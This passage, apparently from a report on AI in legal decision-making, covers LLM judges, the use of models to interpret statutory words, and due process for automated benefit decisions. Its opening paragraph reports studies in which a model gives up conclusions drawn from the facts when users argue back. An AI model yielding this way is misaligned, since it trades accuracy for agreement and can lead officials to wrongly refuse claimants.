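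Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against the conclusion it had reached from the facts alone. The model changed sides 11 to 18 percent of the time when the prompt left out its earlier answer, and 55 to 66 percent of the time when the same argument came as a reply to that answer. This result matters for officials who draft decisions in conversation with a model. They attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that training for helpfulness can produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 changed sides in at most 19 percent of the trials in either set-up.

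Agencies may also give a model similar past cases along with the rules, to keep its decisions consistent. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, a study from November 2026, tested seven models on requests for approval governed by written rules. The researchers changed only the outcomes recorded for the past cases. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, shifted their decisions towards the recorded outcomes. The shift was 39 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and an instruction reduced it but did not remove it. The largest Claude and GPT models did not shift in this way, but the facts of the past cases still influenced all six Claude and GPT models. When the outcomes were removed, these models unexpectedly approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved refusal.

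Neither influence should exist when a written rule decides the matter. In the housing benefit example, an official might wrongly refuse a claimant who earns €1,450, although the limit is €1,500. If a model retrieves that file while deciding the claim of someone with the same income under the same limit, it may wrongly refuse the second claimant too.

### Better at law, or worse at judging?

Posner thinks models are formalist because of the text they are trained on. Judges' published opinions present each result as following from the law, and textbooks and civics lessons repeat this account, which Posner and Saran call the "official story". In the war crimes experiment, the general's character affected the judges' votes, but no judge's written reasons mentioned sympathy. A model trained on such opinions would learn how judges justify decisions, but not everything that leads to them, so Posner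 and Saran doubt that further training on opinions would help.

The theory fits GPT-4o's behaviour as a supposed realist, but it can't be the full explanation. Some models avoided the damages cap, as the judges apparently did, so their training texts must also contain some moral criticism of the law. Developers may also have trained models to respect legal rules. Katz and Zamir's models readily set the rules aside when told to decide justly.

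If the theory is right, a formalist model has a practical weakness as an adviser to someone like Holmes's bad man, who wants to know only what courts will do. GPT-4o's forecast for the 25 judges was nearly the same for Horvat and Vuković, but the real judges treated the two very differently.

Whether the same weakness makes a model a worse judge depends on what role judges should play. On the formalist view, the best models in the experiments do what judges swear to do but often fail to do, because legislators chose to cap damages and a litigant's compensation should not depend on which judge hears her case. On the realist view, legislators cannot foresee every case, and judges prevent absurd or cruel results by bending a rule when necessary. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), discussing the war crimes experiment, concludes that departures from formalism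 are not flaws in judging but "essential features of it".

Posner and Saran lean towards the realists because GPT-4o decided like the students. They argue that if GPT-4o were the better judge, law students would be better judges than professionals, which they find implausible. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked the audience at a lecture in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument assumes that experienced judges differ from students only for the better. Experience may teach judges when a rule would do harm, but it may also teach them that they can usually follow their instincts without consequences. Students could also be better at applying a precedent in an hour but worse at running a trial.

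The two experiments also support the realists to different degrees. A judge who refused to apply the damages cap was responding to how the law affected an injured person, and Kansas's highest court later struck down the cap. The votes in the war crimes case are much harder to defend. Horvat's reconciliation work might have been a reason for a shorter sentence, but the judges were deciding whether he was guilty, and two men who had done the same things should get the same verdict.

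Judges also depart from the law in ways that are harsher on defendants. The New York bail judges described earlier treated low-risk people accused of serious offences as dangerous, although the law required them to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Posner and Saran mention this as a possible vindication of formalism, but add that such partial defiance of a statute may be a normal part of how a legal system adapts.

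It also matters whether a judge departs from a rule openly. The two Wyoming judges who relied on public policy said so, which meant Rodgers could have asked a higher court to reject that reason. An unsympathetic defendant in the war crimes case could not have challenged the real reason for his treatment, because no opinion stated it.

A model that always follows the rule avoids this kind of hidden favouritism, but it also makes no open exceptions unless the law or its instructions provide for them. If one model decided every case under a standard such as South Dakota's, it would settle what the standard means for everyone. Courts now work this out partly through disagreement between judges, which appeals can then resolve. Posner and Saran value this variety among judges and doubt that a model could reproduce it.

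They propose limiting AI judges to low-stakes disputes in which rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. For close cases, Posner said in the same lecture, he would want a person to "flip the coin", so that others could argue with the result. He presumably did not mean a literal coin toss, which Virginia's highest court did not accept from a human judge. The judges in the war crimes case would have made such argument possible only if they had written down what actually influenced them.

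## Can large language models say what the words of a law mean?

In the car accident experiment, nobody disputed what "the place of the accident" meant, so the models could apply Wyoming's rule directly. In many real cases, the parties agree on what happened but disagree about whether a word in a statute or contract covers it. The judge then has to interpret the word before applying it.

### A trampoline in the ground

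James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline for a customer. He dug a pit, built a retaining wall, fitted the mat and added a decorative wooden border. A child who was injured on the trampoline later sued, and Snell asked his insurer, United Specialty, to defend him. The policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping" but didn't define the word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer.

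A judge interpreting "landscaping" can ask what ordinary people mean by it. She can also ask what the insurance policy was for, and perhaps conclude that an insurer who priced the risks of lawns and patios never agreed to cover trampoline injuries. She may have to follow an earlier court's ruling on the word. Other law can also limit her choice. If the word were in a criminal statute, for example, the constitution might stop her from punishing someone under a reading that nobody could have foreseen. These sources can conflict, and the word alone doesn't determine which should prevail.

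The court decided Snell's case without ruling on what "landscaping" means. Alabama's highest court had held that a customer's application is part of the policy, and Snell had denied in his application that he did "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection". Judge Kevin Newsom joined the decision although he thought the Alabama court had misread the state's statute, which lacks a comma that the court's reading seemed to need. Federal judges must follow a state's highest court on the meaning of state law, so Newsom applied the Alabama precedent instead of what he considered the natural meaning of the text.

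Before the court took that route, Newsom had spent hours on the word "landscaping," as he explained in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. Webster's dictionary defined landscaping as altering the plant cover, which would exclude a trampoline. Snell's lawyers had cited Wikipedia, whose definition included any activity that changes the visible features of land. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude a garden path, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement, which Newsom had done himself and thought of as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's project didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and distrusted the instinct.

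Newsom then had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer was that the word covers changes to the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", including paths, fences and water features. ChatGPT also answered yes when asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. Google's Bard replied that this was "a matter of opinion" and depended on how broadly one defined the word. Newsom published the questions and answers and suggested that judges consider using such models alongside dictionaries.

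### How word use could become evidence

Newsom is a textualist, a judge who gives legal words the meaning they ordinarily had when lawmakers or contracting parties adopted them. Ordinary meaning depends on how people talk, and large language models learn from a huge amount of human writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, learned from more than 400 billion words.

During training, the model adjusts a long list of numbers for each word until it predicts text well. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. A mechanism called attention then adjusts the numbers to fit the rest of the passage, so that "bat" is represented differently in a sentence about caves than in one about baseball. If thousands of contractors, advertisers and homeowners mention patios, ponds and retaining walls when they write about landscaping, but hardly ever mention trampolines, the model's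 numbers will reflect that pattern even if none of those writers ever defined the word.

"Generative Interpretation", an article by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, proposes using large language models to interpret contracts. One of its methods measures how close a model's numerical representations of two expressions are. Arbel and Hoffman also suggest asking a model how confident it is in a reading. Their case requires only that the models be harder to misuse than existing tools, not that they be perfect.

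Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tested the idea on Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. They compared GPT's answers with a survey in which the legal scholar Kevin Tobia had asked about 2,800 English speakers whether buses, bicycles, ambulances and other things were vehicles. Pruss and Allen (2025) recount in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that Engel and McAdams tried several prompts before settling on one that asked GPT to estimate how many of the survey's participants would call each object a vehicle, on a seven-point scale from almost none to almost all. The answers were close enough to the survey results that Engel and McAdams considered the method promising.

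This support is weaker than it seems, because Engel and McAdams chose the prompt by comparing its results with the survey. Pruss and Allen object that Engel and McAdams decided which outcome was correct and then adjusted the queries until the model reproduced it. Newsom could not choose his prompt this way, because nobody had surveyed the public about trampolines. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the prompt using "vehicle", then try it unchanged on other words and compare the results with surveys carried out after the model's training had ended.

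Newsom defended the use of models partly by pointing to weaknesses in the alternatives. A survey for every disputed word would cost too much. Corpus linguistics, which counts how a word occurs in a large collection of texts, requires somebody to choose the texts. Judges who use dictionaries pick from competing definitions and seldom explain their choice. He conceded that models may underrepresent people who write little online and can miss regional meanings. ChatGPT defined "toboggan" for him only as a sled, though in parts of the United States it also means a knitted cap.

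Brandon Waldon and colleagues point out that training text includes dictionaries, textbooks and online arguments about what words mean, so a model may be repeating what people say about a word instead of working out how they use it. ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" reads like a dictionary entry. If it came from a dictionary, Newsom was relying on that dictionary without knowing which one it was or who wrote it. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert add that outsiders know too little about the training data to tell whether it represents ordinary speech. Developers also adjust models using ratings from human workers, many of whom are not native speakers of English.

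### Thirty answers about a robbery

Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a shop cashier, took the money from the till and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. In *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) upheld the increase because its precedents applied the phrase to any robber whose gun kept a victim from leaving. Judge Newsom agreed that he had to follow those precedents but wrote separately to argue that they were wrong.

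He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The answers differed in length and examples but shared what he called a "common core", which was that physical restraint required tangible force, from a person's body or an object such as handcuffs. The variation worried him at first, but he then decided that it made the models more convincing, since people stopped in the street would also answer in slightly different words.

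Newsom's thirty answers, however, came from three models, not from thirty people with separate experiences of English. Their agreement also shows only that the models were consistent. The answers agreed less on borderline cases, where disputes tend to arise. Four of Claude's ten answers listed blocking someone's path as a form of restraint, while three didn't mention blocking or barriers. Other federal courts have upheld longer sentences for robbers who pointed guns and also blocked a victim's path or the doors. A judge in such a case might find support for either side, depending on which of Claude's answers she read.

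Another judge on the panel, Rosenbaum, reached Newsom's conclusion without a model. She looked up "physically" and "restrained" separately, and argued that "physically" would be redundant if frightening someone into staying still were enough. The examples in the official commentary were victims whom a robber had tied, bound or locked up. By her count, at least five federal appeals courts read the phrase narrowly, and four besides her own read it broadly. Part of the dispute concerned the words "such as" before those examples, which the Eleventh Circuit had treated as permission to go beyond them. Newsom didn't mention the commentary in his question to the models, so their answers couldn't address this point.

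### The same question, asked differently

In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (March 2025), Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman asked two models Newsom's trampoline question ten times each. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini 1.5, from the family that had replaced Bard, leaned towards no all ten times, usually answering that such a trampoline was "generally not considered" landscaping. Google had retired Bard three months before the court published Newsom's concurrence, so his readers could no longer check its answer. A judge who used only one of these models would not have discovered the disagreement by repeating the question, as Newsom did in Deleon's case, because each model gave ten consistent answers.

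Small changes in how a question is worded can also change a model's answer. Jonathan Choi took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's article and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. The models' preferences changed considerably from one paraphrase to another, although some paraphrases altered more than the style. Waldon and colleagues set out to get contrary answers by rewording Newsom's questions, and they succeeded. Their result shows that a motivated lawyer could do the same, but not how often it would happen by accident.

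The most systematic test is *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), first titled "Not Ready for the Bench". It tested 15 models on 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies, each with a customer, a definition of the cover and a loss. Each model received every scenario in nine wordings that differed in form but not in substance. One wording asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the options to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the customer was covered, or that the customer was not covered.

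In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one wording produced a different answer from the others. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios under the plainest wording, so they were almost certainly not responding to the facts. A version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was asked in one wording whether it agreed that the customer was covered, and in another whether it agreed that the customer was not. The share of customers it treated as covered differed by 46 percentage points between the two.

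Requiring the same answer to all nine wordings is a strict test, especially since one wording asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which people also find hard to follow. When the researchers left out the four wordings whose answers most often differed from the rest, the remaining five agreed in a third of cases. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the smaller models. At least seven of its nine answers matched in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

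Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who had judged the same scenarios in an earlier study, about 30 people per scenario. GPT-4's answers came closest to theirs. The researchers could predict the majority's view 83 percent of the time from GPT-4's answers to the plainest wording, using a cut-off they had set with reference to the human answers. Always predicting "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time.

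One of GPT-4's worst errors concerned an artist who filled her bath with paint to dip sculptures. The bath cracked and the paint ruined her walls. Her insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 percent of people did, perhaps because paint isn't water. The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the error. Its writer told the model to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bath inside a house is plainly an internal source. The writer had picked the wrong words to ask about, which is also easy to do in a real case.

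Most of the 15 models had little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose such models because Newsom's argument depends on the amount of ordinary language that models learn from. Their results are good evidence against that argument but poor evidence about current commercial systems. In a follow-up, Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with new human answers. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, changes of wording affected its answers relatively little, but they still didn't match people's answers well. GPT-5 has since had successors, and stability may improve further, but the follow-up suggests that greater stability need not bring a model's answers closer to ordinary speakers' views.

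### When people disagree about a word

Whether 83 percent is good enough depends on what one compares it with. Purushothama and colleagues think that an error in one of every six cases defeats the purpose of the tool. In a separate study of words that American courts had already interpreted, Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 percent of the questions, and on 83 percent of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. He concluded that models could track the public's understanding at least as well as courts do. The two studies report similar figures. If judges misread ordinary language as often, a model with this error rate could still be useful as a second opinion, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the judge.

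A score based on majorities also treats agreement among 16 of 30 people the same as agreement among all 30, which the law may not do. Many American courts interpret an ambiguous insurance policy in the customer's favour. If ordinary speakers were evenly divided over whether Snell's work was landscaping, and his application had said nothing about playground equipment, that division could have won him the case. Gemini's "generally not" would have counted against him. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that Newsom's method assumes both that there is a single correct answer and that a capable model can supply it, and that most critics have attacked only the second assumption. Bard's reply that the question was a matter of opinion may have been the most informative answer Newsom received, although it looked the least helpful.

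Newsom recognised part of this difficulty and suggested that judges ask a model the same question many times and report how often it says yes. But that percentage measures how the model's answers vary, and the proportion of people who would say yes can be quite different. GPT-4 favoured calling the trampoline landscaping ten times out of ten, but the public is unlikely to be unanimous.

He also came to regret asking about the trampoline directly. He thought a model is best used to give a general definition, as a dictionary does, and that the judge should apply it. The experiments on insurance scenarios therefore tested a kind of question he no longer recommends. But a general definition leaves much of the dispute unresolved. ChatGPT's definition included work done for "practical purposes", and someone still had to decide whether bouncing on a trampoline is a practical purpose.

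### If the models were always right

If a future model gave the same answer however a judge phrased the question, and always matched a proper survey of ordinary speakers, the objections based on unstable or inaccurate answers would disappear. The remaining objections would concern what a judge is supposed to be doing.

Pruss and Allen argue that using a model hides choices that judges make, above all about context. In Snell's case, a judge could ask a model about "landscaping" alone, or add that the word appears in a contractor's insurance policy, or that the contractor had denied installing playground equipment. Each question may have a different right answer, and a perfect model would answer each one correctly. Someone must still choose the question, just as judges now choose among dictionaries. In 2022 a Florida judge struck down a federal mask rule for public transport, partly because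 she read "sanitation" as cleaning something rather than keeping it clean. Other scholars analysed the same word with similar methods and reached the opposite conclusion.

This argument would hold however much the technology improved, but it applies to every method of finding ordinary meaning, so it doesn't show that a model is worse than a dictionary. A judge who publishes her prompts, as Newsom did, reveals at least one of her choices. She may still leave out the prompts she tried and abandoned, which is why Pruss and Allen expect "LLM-shopping" to follow dictionary-shopping.

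Courts could reduce such shopping by agreeing on one model and one form of question. Andrew Coan and Harry Surden, who studied the use of AI to interpret constitutions, argue that much of the discretion would then pass to the developers, whose choices of data and training affect the answers. They also think that framing the prompt raises most of the value questions that have long troubled theorists of interpretation. If the model matched surveys, the objection about developers would be much weaker, since they could have distorted little, but the objection about framing would remain. A judge who asks a model about "cruel and unusual punishments" in the US Constitution must first decide whether she wants the understanding of readers in 1791, when the phrase became law, or that of readers today. Even a model that was perfectly accurate about modern English could not make that decision for her,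 and if she chose 1791, it would describe the usage of the wrong period.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case, two justices both claimed to follow the text of a law but disagreed about what it meant. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against a person because of "sex". Justice Gorsuch reasoned from the ordinary meaning of the words that this protects gay and transgender workers, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not fire a woman for the same thing. Justice Alito replied that if a pollster had surveyed every living American in 1964, hardly anyone would have read the Act that way. A perfect model of 1964 English might have confirmed both Gorsuch's account of the individual words and Alito's prediction about the survey, without resolving their disagreement.

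Pruss and Allen's second argument is that a survey cannot discover ordinary meaning. Leading textualists describe ordinary meaning as what a reasonable or hypothetical reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable involves values. On this view, a model that matches a survey has not necessarily found the legal meaning. That seems right, but the survey still deserves some weight, though less. A reasonable reader of Snell's policy presumably knows how builders and homeowners talk, and Pruss and Allen accept that the ideal of a reasonable reader rests partly on how real people use words.

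Pruss and Allen's last argument is about authority. Chief Justice John Roberts once remarked from the bench that the most useful way to settle such questions would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Pruss and Allen answer that a judge who let a poll, or a model used in place of one, make her decision would be failing in her duty to decide the case, as she would if she tossed a coin. Making the poll or model more accurate would not answer this objection. But it applies only to a judge who treats the answer as final, and Newsom emphatically rejected that use. He had his own good reasons for resisting ChatGPT's yes, including his reaction to the photographs, and the court decided the case on another ground.

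A judge can also defer to a model without intending to. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to models mainly in hard cases, when they are stuck, and that a single confident answer can then anchor their thinking. Newsom consulted ChatGPT after struggling for hours to decide. The risk is smaller when somebody can check the answer. In an animal-cruelty appeal, Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's highest court asked ChatGPT whether being shut in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm a dog. A vet could confirm or correct the reply, but no expert can confirm that installing a trampoline counts as landscaping.

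Waldon and colleagues suggest asking a model for the strongest argument on each side instead of a verdict. For Snell, one argument might rest on the retaining wall and the altered ground, and the other on the fact that people buy a trampoline to jump on. The lawyers could answer both arguments, which they could not do if the judge consulted the model privately after the hearing. Nielsen and colleagues doubt that this removes the danger, because the way the model presents the two arguments can influence a judge as much as a verdict would.

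## Why do procedural guarantees matter when a machine decides about rights?

When a judge consults a language model in private, the losing party never gets a chance to answer what the model wrote. That is unfair even if the model was right. It is worse when a machine makes the whole decision, because the person affected may not know what evidence it used, or even that a machine decided.

### Six guarantees

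When the state threatens to take away a person's right, that person can usually expect six guarantees, although legal systems differ on the details. Each guarantee can catch mistakes that the others would miss.

| Guarantee | What the person gets | Mistakes it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning of what the state proposes and why, in time to respond | An accusation she could answer in one sentence, or one meant for somebody else |
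| Access to the evidence | The documents, data and calculations used against her | A wrong payroll figure or a faulty formula |
| Hearing | A chance to give her own evidence and arguments to whoever decides | Facts that no form asked about, or a lying witness |
| Impartial decision-maker | Someone with no stake in the result and no part in the original decision | Bias, and reluctance to admit one's own mistake |
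| Reasons | A statement of the law and evidence behind the result | A ground that the law doesn't allow, or an argument that nobody considered |
| Appeal | A second body with the power to change the decision | A misreading of the law, which may affect many other people |

The guarantees also depend on each other. Michigan's claimants could appeal MiDAS's fraud findings, but that right was of little use to those who learned of the finding after the deadline.

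One justification for procedural guarantees is that they reduce errors, because the person affected often knows something the official doesn't. Another is that a state that takes something from a person owes her an answer, even if nothing she says could change the result. If a machine never made mistakes, the first justification would give no reason for a hearing, but under the second a claimant could still insist on putting her case and knowing why she lost, just as a student who deserved to fail an exam may still ask to see the marked paper.

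### Goldberg v. Kelly

In the late 1960s, New York welfare officials stopped a woman's benefits after her landlady wrongly told them that her husband visited every night. She was entitled to a hearing only after the benefits stopped, and she waited four months for it. Meanwhile she couldn't pay the rent, so she and her four small children lost their apartment and moved in with her sister, who had nine children and was also on welfare. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a 1969 comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes what happened to her. She joined a class action that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the leading American case on such hearings.

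Before New York City stopped anyone's welfare payments, a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, a letter gave the reasons seven days in advance, and the recipient could send a written statement to a more senior official. The court found no fault with the notice, but objected that recipients could not appear before the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them. It required that opportunity before payments stopped, because someone wrongly cut off has nothing to live on while she waits, and having to find money for food and rent leaves her less able to fight the decision.

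Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that a letter was not enough, because most recipients lacked the education to write one effectively and couldn't adapt it to whatever seemed to trouble the official reading it. Recipients couldn't safely rely on the caseworker to speak for them either, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them. The official had to decide solely on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing, and give reasons to show that he had done so. The statement of reasons could be short, and the city didn't have to provide a lawyer.

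A statistical score is hard to reconcile with the requirement about evidence. In the housing benefit example, a claimant scored 0.30 partly because officials had refused other people from her postcode. Nobody would present those refusals at her hearing, and she could not question the officials who made them.

Justice Black, one of three dissenters, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were not entitled to the money, some of them fraudsters, and would rarely get it back.

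### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the US Supreme Court gave more weight to cost than it had six years earlier in Goldberg v. Kelly. Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to explain why it thought he had recovered. He disagreed in writing, and the agency stopped his benefits. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he would have waited more than a year for a decision.

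In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Powell, who later wrote the opinion upholding the disability tables, held that this was enough. He weighed three factors, which American courts still use:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
3. what the safeguard would cost the government, in money and administrative effort.

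Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so Powell thought Eldridge was probably less desperate than a welfare recipient. The main question was also medical, and doctors could answer it in written reports, so a hearing would add less than in a case that depended on whether a landlady was lying.

A hypothetical case shows how the factors work together. An agency's software stops the benefits of 10,000 people, and 5 percent of the decisions are wrong. If a hearing beforehand would correct 60 percent of the errors, hearings would save 300 people from wrongful termination. At €200 each, hearings for everyone would cost €2 million, or about €6,700 for each person saved, which would be justified if a wrongful termination cost its victim €8,000. If only 1 percent of the decisions were wrong, the hearings would save 60 people at about €33,000 each, and an agency could reasonably refuse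 to hold them.

The calculation needs an error rate, and agencies often don't have a reliable one. In Eldridge's case, one side cited a reversal rate of 58.6 percent, which covered only appealed decisions, and the other cited an overall rate of 3.3 percent. Neither rate counts the mistakes that no one challenged. If 85 percent of the software's findings were wrong, as with MiDAS, the same hearings would save 5,100 people.

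The harm also goes beyond lost income. Eldridge could have recovered his back payments if he had won, but Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

The calculation also treats the 500 errors as separate, but software errors often have a single cause. One hearing that exposed a faulty line of code could correct all 500 decisions and prevent the same error in later cases, whereas 10,000 hearings before officials who trusted the software might correct none. Finding the fault may take an expert. If she charges €50,000, no claimant with €8,000 at stake would hire her alone, but her fee comes to €100 for each of the 500 people affected. The American law professor Danielle Citron made this point in *Technological Due Process* (2008), arguing that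 the *Mathews* test deals poorly with the high fixed cost of deciphering a system and the accumulating benefits of correcting it.

Finally, the calculation gives no value to hearings for the 9,500 people whom the software rightly cut off. That is correct if procedure exists only to prevent errors. But if the state owes an answer to anyone whose benefit it takes away, those people have a claim to a hearing too, although it is hard to say how much the state should spend on providing one.

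### Code as rule-making

Citron's larger argument was that software blurs the line American law draws between making general rules and deciding individual cases. An agency making a rule usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments, while an agency deciding one person's case has to give that person notice and a hearing. Each procedure makes up for what the other lacks. Carmen Campbell, for example, could not dispute the number of jobs in the economy at her hearing, but the government had settled that question in a published regulation.

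A programmer who misreads a regulation in effect makes a new rule and applies it to everyone, without public comment or a hearing. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers put in more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. One denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law.

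In "Technological Due Process", Danielle Citron proposed that automated systems record which rules they applied in each case, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer's decision. She also proposed that agencies let the public examine and test the code, and leave the application of legal standards to people. Of these measures, the record would have helped Robodebt's victims most, because an entry showing that the software had divided a year's income by 26 would have revealed the error to anyone paid by the fortnight. A record is less useful with a statistical model, because even a log of every multiplication may contain no step that corresponds to a rule.

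### Secret scores in Houston

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had almost every guarantee in the table but still could not defend themselves. From 2011 the school district rated them partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and added low scores to its grounds for not renewing contracts.

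Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses, give evidence to a hearing examiner and address the school board. But SAS treated its formula as a trade secret, and Education Week (2017) reports that the district couldn't see how the company calculated the scores either. The union president identified 12 members with permanent contracts who were at risk of dismissal because of low scores. All of them resigned, retired or moved to another post before any hearing took place.

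The teachers sued, and the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) describes how little anyone could check. The school district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than a teacher had. The district also told teachers that it wouldn't recalculate a score found to contain a mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. A teacher who wanted to verify her own score therefore needed the data behind all the others.

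The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for using drugs. A laboratory had found traces of cocaine in their urine and then destroyed the samples. The controllers could cross-examine the laboratory's director but couldn't have the samples retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The judge thought the teachers' position was worse in one respect, because a second laboratory can retest urine if the sample is kept, but nobody outside SAS could repeat its calculation.

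The district argued that a score was only one factor, which is how Wisconsin's highest court had treated COMPAS scores in Eric Loomis's case. The judge didn't believe that a hearing officer would feel free to ignore a number that the district used to decide which teachers were ineffective. He also refused to weigh the company's trade secrets against the teachers' rights. He wrote that SAS could keep its formula secret, but the district could not dismiss teachers based on it.

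The judge said the purpose of due process was to produce decisions that are "both fair and accurate", which covers both justifications. But by accuracy he meant only that SAS had applied its own formula correctly to the right data. The teachers also argued that the formula did not measure good teaching, and they lost on that point because American constitutional law lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they are not irrational. A published formula could therefore have satisfied the judge even if it measured good teaching poorly.

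His ruling only allowed the procedural claim to go to trial, and the parties settled in October 2017. According to the union's statement, which Ravitch (2017) reproduced, the district agreed not to dismiss a teacher over such a score as long as she can't independently test or challenge it.

### Idaho's budget tool

The Idaho model whose strange deductions for neurological impairments came out in a lawsuit also failed on procedure. It set yearly budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who lived outside institutions. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, an assessor visited each person and ticked boxes on a six-page form. The software then started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, K.C., it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age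 and added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, before making other adjustments.

In July 2011 the state changed the fixed sum, the variables and the weights. According to the legal research site midpage, many budgets then fell, and the notices gave only the new amount. Courthouse News reported that the plaintiffs alleged cuts of up to 42 percent. The court restored the old budgets until the state could produce an adequate notice, and rejected the state's drafts. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes the judge's objection that one version told people only that several factors might have affected their budgets, not which ones had.

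The notice described in the 2016 decision came with copies of the assessor's form and the calculation. Even so, she could not have learned from a sheet like K.C.'s why she was getting less than the year before. If her needs had stayed the same, she would have seen the same boxes ticked and a smaller total, because the formula had changed. In Citron's terms, she needed the reasons for a new rule, but the sheet showed only how the rule was applied.

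Access to the evidence mattered too, because the data behind the tool was poor. The department built the tool from 733 of its 3,512 records, discarding most of the others for missing or implausible information, such as a yearly budget of $24 million. It argued that the remaining sample was large enough, but the judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found. The department had never checked how many people received too little. Its own program manager thought that up to 15 percent, about 540 people, might need a larger budget. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but the judge answered that "averages do not negate specifics".

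The hearing was the weakest part of the process, because the hearing officer had no power to change a budget. For a time, people could ask a person to reconsider the budget the software had set, and reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they looked at. That figure suggests the review was catching real mistakes, though it isn't the tool's error rate, since people with inadequate budgets were more likely to ask. The department abolished this review, leaving the hearing and an informal review by a manager, who could raise a budget only to protect someone's health and safety.

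The court held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The parties settled in 2016, and the state agreed to develop a new system. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to introduce a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed an expert, called a special master, to speed things up. The ACLU represented the plaintiffs, so this is one side's account.

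### Article 6 of the European Convention

The main source of these guarantees in Europe is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It entitles anyone whose civil rights or obligations are in dispute, or who faces a criminal charge, to a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the article to welfare benefits since the 1980s.

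An agency's first decision doesn't have to meet these conditions if the person can then take it to a court with full power to review the facts and the law. Article 6 therefore leaves room for a program to make the first decision in a benefit claim. A problem arises if the reviewing judge can't find out how the program reached its answer and simply accepts it.

Two older cases about human experts suggest how the court might see this. In *Feldbrugge v. the Netherlands* (1986), a woman lost her sickness allowance because doctors thought she was fit to work. The court found a violation because the head of the appeals board had relied on medical reports without hearing her or letting her read them. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), the parents of a young woman who died after hospital treatment could criticise an expert's report in court, but had not been able to take part while the expert prepared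 it. The court held that the chance to criticise the report came too late, because it dealt with a technical question outside the judges' knowledge and was likely to have a dominant influence on their decision.

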